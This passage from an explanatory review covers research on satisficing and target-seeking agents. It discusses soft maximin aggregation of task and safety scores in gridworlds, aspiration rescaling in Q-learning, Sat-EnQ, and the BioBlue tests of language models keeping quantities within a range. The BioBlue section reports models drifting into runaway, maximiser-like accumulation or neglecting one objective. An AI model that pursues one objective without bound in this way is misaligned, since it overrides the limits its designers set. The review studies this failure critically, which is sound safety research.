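Offsetting a loss of 1 on one objective then requires a gain of about 4.6 on the other, and offsetting a loss of 3 requires a gain of about 190 million. This approach is called soft maximin because a strict maximin rule would consider only the worst-performing objective.

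The comparison used four small simulated worlds. In BreakableBottles, an agent carries bottles to a destination and may drop one if it carries two at once. In UnbreakableBottles, it can pick up the bottles it drops. In Doors, the agent should close doors behind it, and in Sokoban, it should avoid pushing a box into a corner, because it cannot get the box out again. The table gives the average combined score for task and safety over 5,000 episodes of learning.

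| World | Thresholded method | Smooth method | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.81 | 6.54 | 1.48 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.09 | 27.99 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 3.87 | 4.38 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −10.29 | −14.97 |

The smooth method's advantage was clearest in BreakableBottles, where the thresholded method learned the task slowly and unevenly while it was still learning to be safe. After learning, the thresholded method and the best alternative performed almost equally well. The gain was therefore fewer mistakes while learning, which still matters for an agent that learns in the real world.

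To test whether smoothness explained the advantage, Smith and colleagues rounded the safety values before transforming them. In BreakableBottles, the score was 6.61 with rounding to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 to the nearest 1 and 1.39 to the nearest 100. These results support their explanation that the agent learns faster when small changes affect its score. But the advantage also disappeared when they transformed individual rewards instead of the agent's estimates of total future reward.

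The smooth method has no threshold to tune, but its performance depends on the scale of the safety values. Multiplying them by 10 raised its Sokoban score from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly above the thresholded method's. In BreakableBottles, multiplying them by 100 lowered its score to −3.49. A designer who cannot choose a good threshold may have just as much trouble choosing a good scale.

### Passing a target from state to state

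An agent that aims for a target total reward has to divide that target among many decisions. Dumas, supervised by Jobst Heitzig, adapted Q-learning to do this. In Q-learning, an agent learns to estimate the total future reward after each action. If the target is 10 and the available actions have estimates of 6 and 14, the adapted agent chooses between them with equal probability, so the expected total is 10.

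After each step, the agent needs a new target. The obvious rule is to subtract the reward it just received from the old target, but the remainder may be impossible to achieve. In one of Dumas's examples, an agent with a target of 10 has an equal chance of receiving 15 or 1. If it receives 15, it would then have to lose 5, which it cannot do. If it receives 1, it earns the remaining 9. Its total reward therefore averages (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5, which is above the target of 10.

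Dumas's alternative, aspiration rescaling, also estimates the return if the agent takes the lowest-valued or the highest-valued action at the next step. It works out where the current estimate lies between the two:

λ = (Q − Q_low) / (Q_high − Q_low)

In the next state, the new target lies the same fraction of the way between the lowest and highest values available there. Suppose the agent that receives 1 can earn anything from 0 to 9 more. Then Q_low is 8, Q_high is 12.5 and λ is 2/4.5, or about 0.44. That agent aims for 4 more and ends with 5, so the average is (15 + 5)/2 = 10, as intended.

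The rule has a known weakness of limits on averages. It meets the target by having the agent do badly after bad luck, to offset the better results it might have had with good luck.

Dumas proved that rescaling keeps the average on target if the estimates are exact. The deep versions, which replaced the table of estimates with neural networks, often missed the target. In tests on a repeated choice between slot machines, a boat race on a grid and a walk across an empty room, subtracting the reward gave more stable results than rescaling. Rescaling needs accurate numbers from three networks that depend on each other, while a maximiser only needs to rank its actions correctly.

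In one version of the update, the networks' estimates were too low early in training, so the agent chose the highest-reward actions to reach its target. A target agent that underestimates what it can achieve may therefore behave like a maximiser, at least for a while. A later version learned its upper and lower estimates separately. After a million steps, rescaling matched subtraction on the slot machines and the boat race, but this version still did poorly in the empty room.

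*Sat-EnQ* (Çiftçi, 2025) aims for "good enough" only in the first stage of training. Small networks learn with a cap on their estimates of future reward, and then a larger network learns from them and maximises as usual. On CartPole, a simulated balancing task, none of its ten runs failed badly, while half of a standard method's runs did. On Acrobot, where reward is rare, *Sat-EnQ* never succeeded, while the standard method succeeded 95% of the time. Çiftçi attributes this to the cap discouraging exploration. The cause of the results is somewhat unclear, because the paper describes another part of the training as discouraging estimates above the threshold, but the formula it gives penalises estimates below it.

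### Language models asked to stay within a range

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold a quantity near a target when prompted to. It ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model chose how much to add to the quantity, which also changed by a random amount between −5 and 3. The random change averages −1, so adding about one unit per step is enough to keep the quantity steady.

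The model earned 1 for each unit it added. If the level was more than 10 away from the target in either direction, the model lost 10 for every unit of distance. A level 11 above the target therefore lost 110, so overshooting was not worth the extra reward. The model received these rewards as separate numbers, along with the history of its earlier choices. In another version, the model controlled two levels with independent random changes.

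Some runs went well throughout, and in many others the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. It might then add more and more, far beyond the target range, or pursue one objective and neglect the other. The models could add nothing and wait for an excess to fall when they managed a single level, but they had trouble doing this with two, even though neither level affected the other.

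Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to the behaviour of runaway maximisers, and emphasise that the models lost reward by failing and so were not gaming the metric. Stating a two-sided target clearly therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep to it. But the experiment did not train the models on the rewards, so it cannot show how training on a two-sided reward would affect their behaviour.

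The evidence for a tendency to maximise is also weak. Both models were small and dated from 2024, and the researchers identified many of the patterns by reading logs. The researchers suggest that even the runaway cases may come from a model's habit of repeating its own earlier outputs. The tasks can be done without the history, so rerunning them with the history removed would be a simple test of this.
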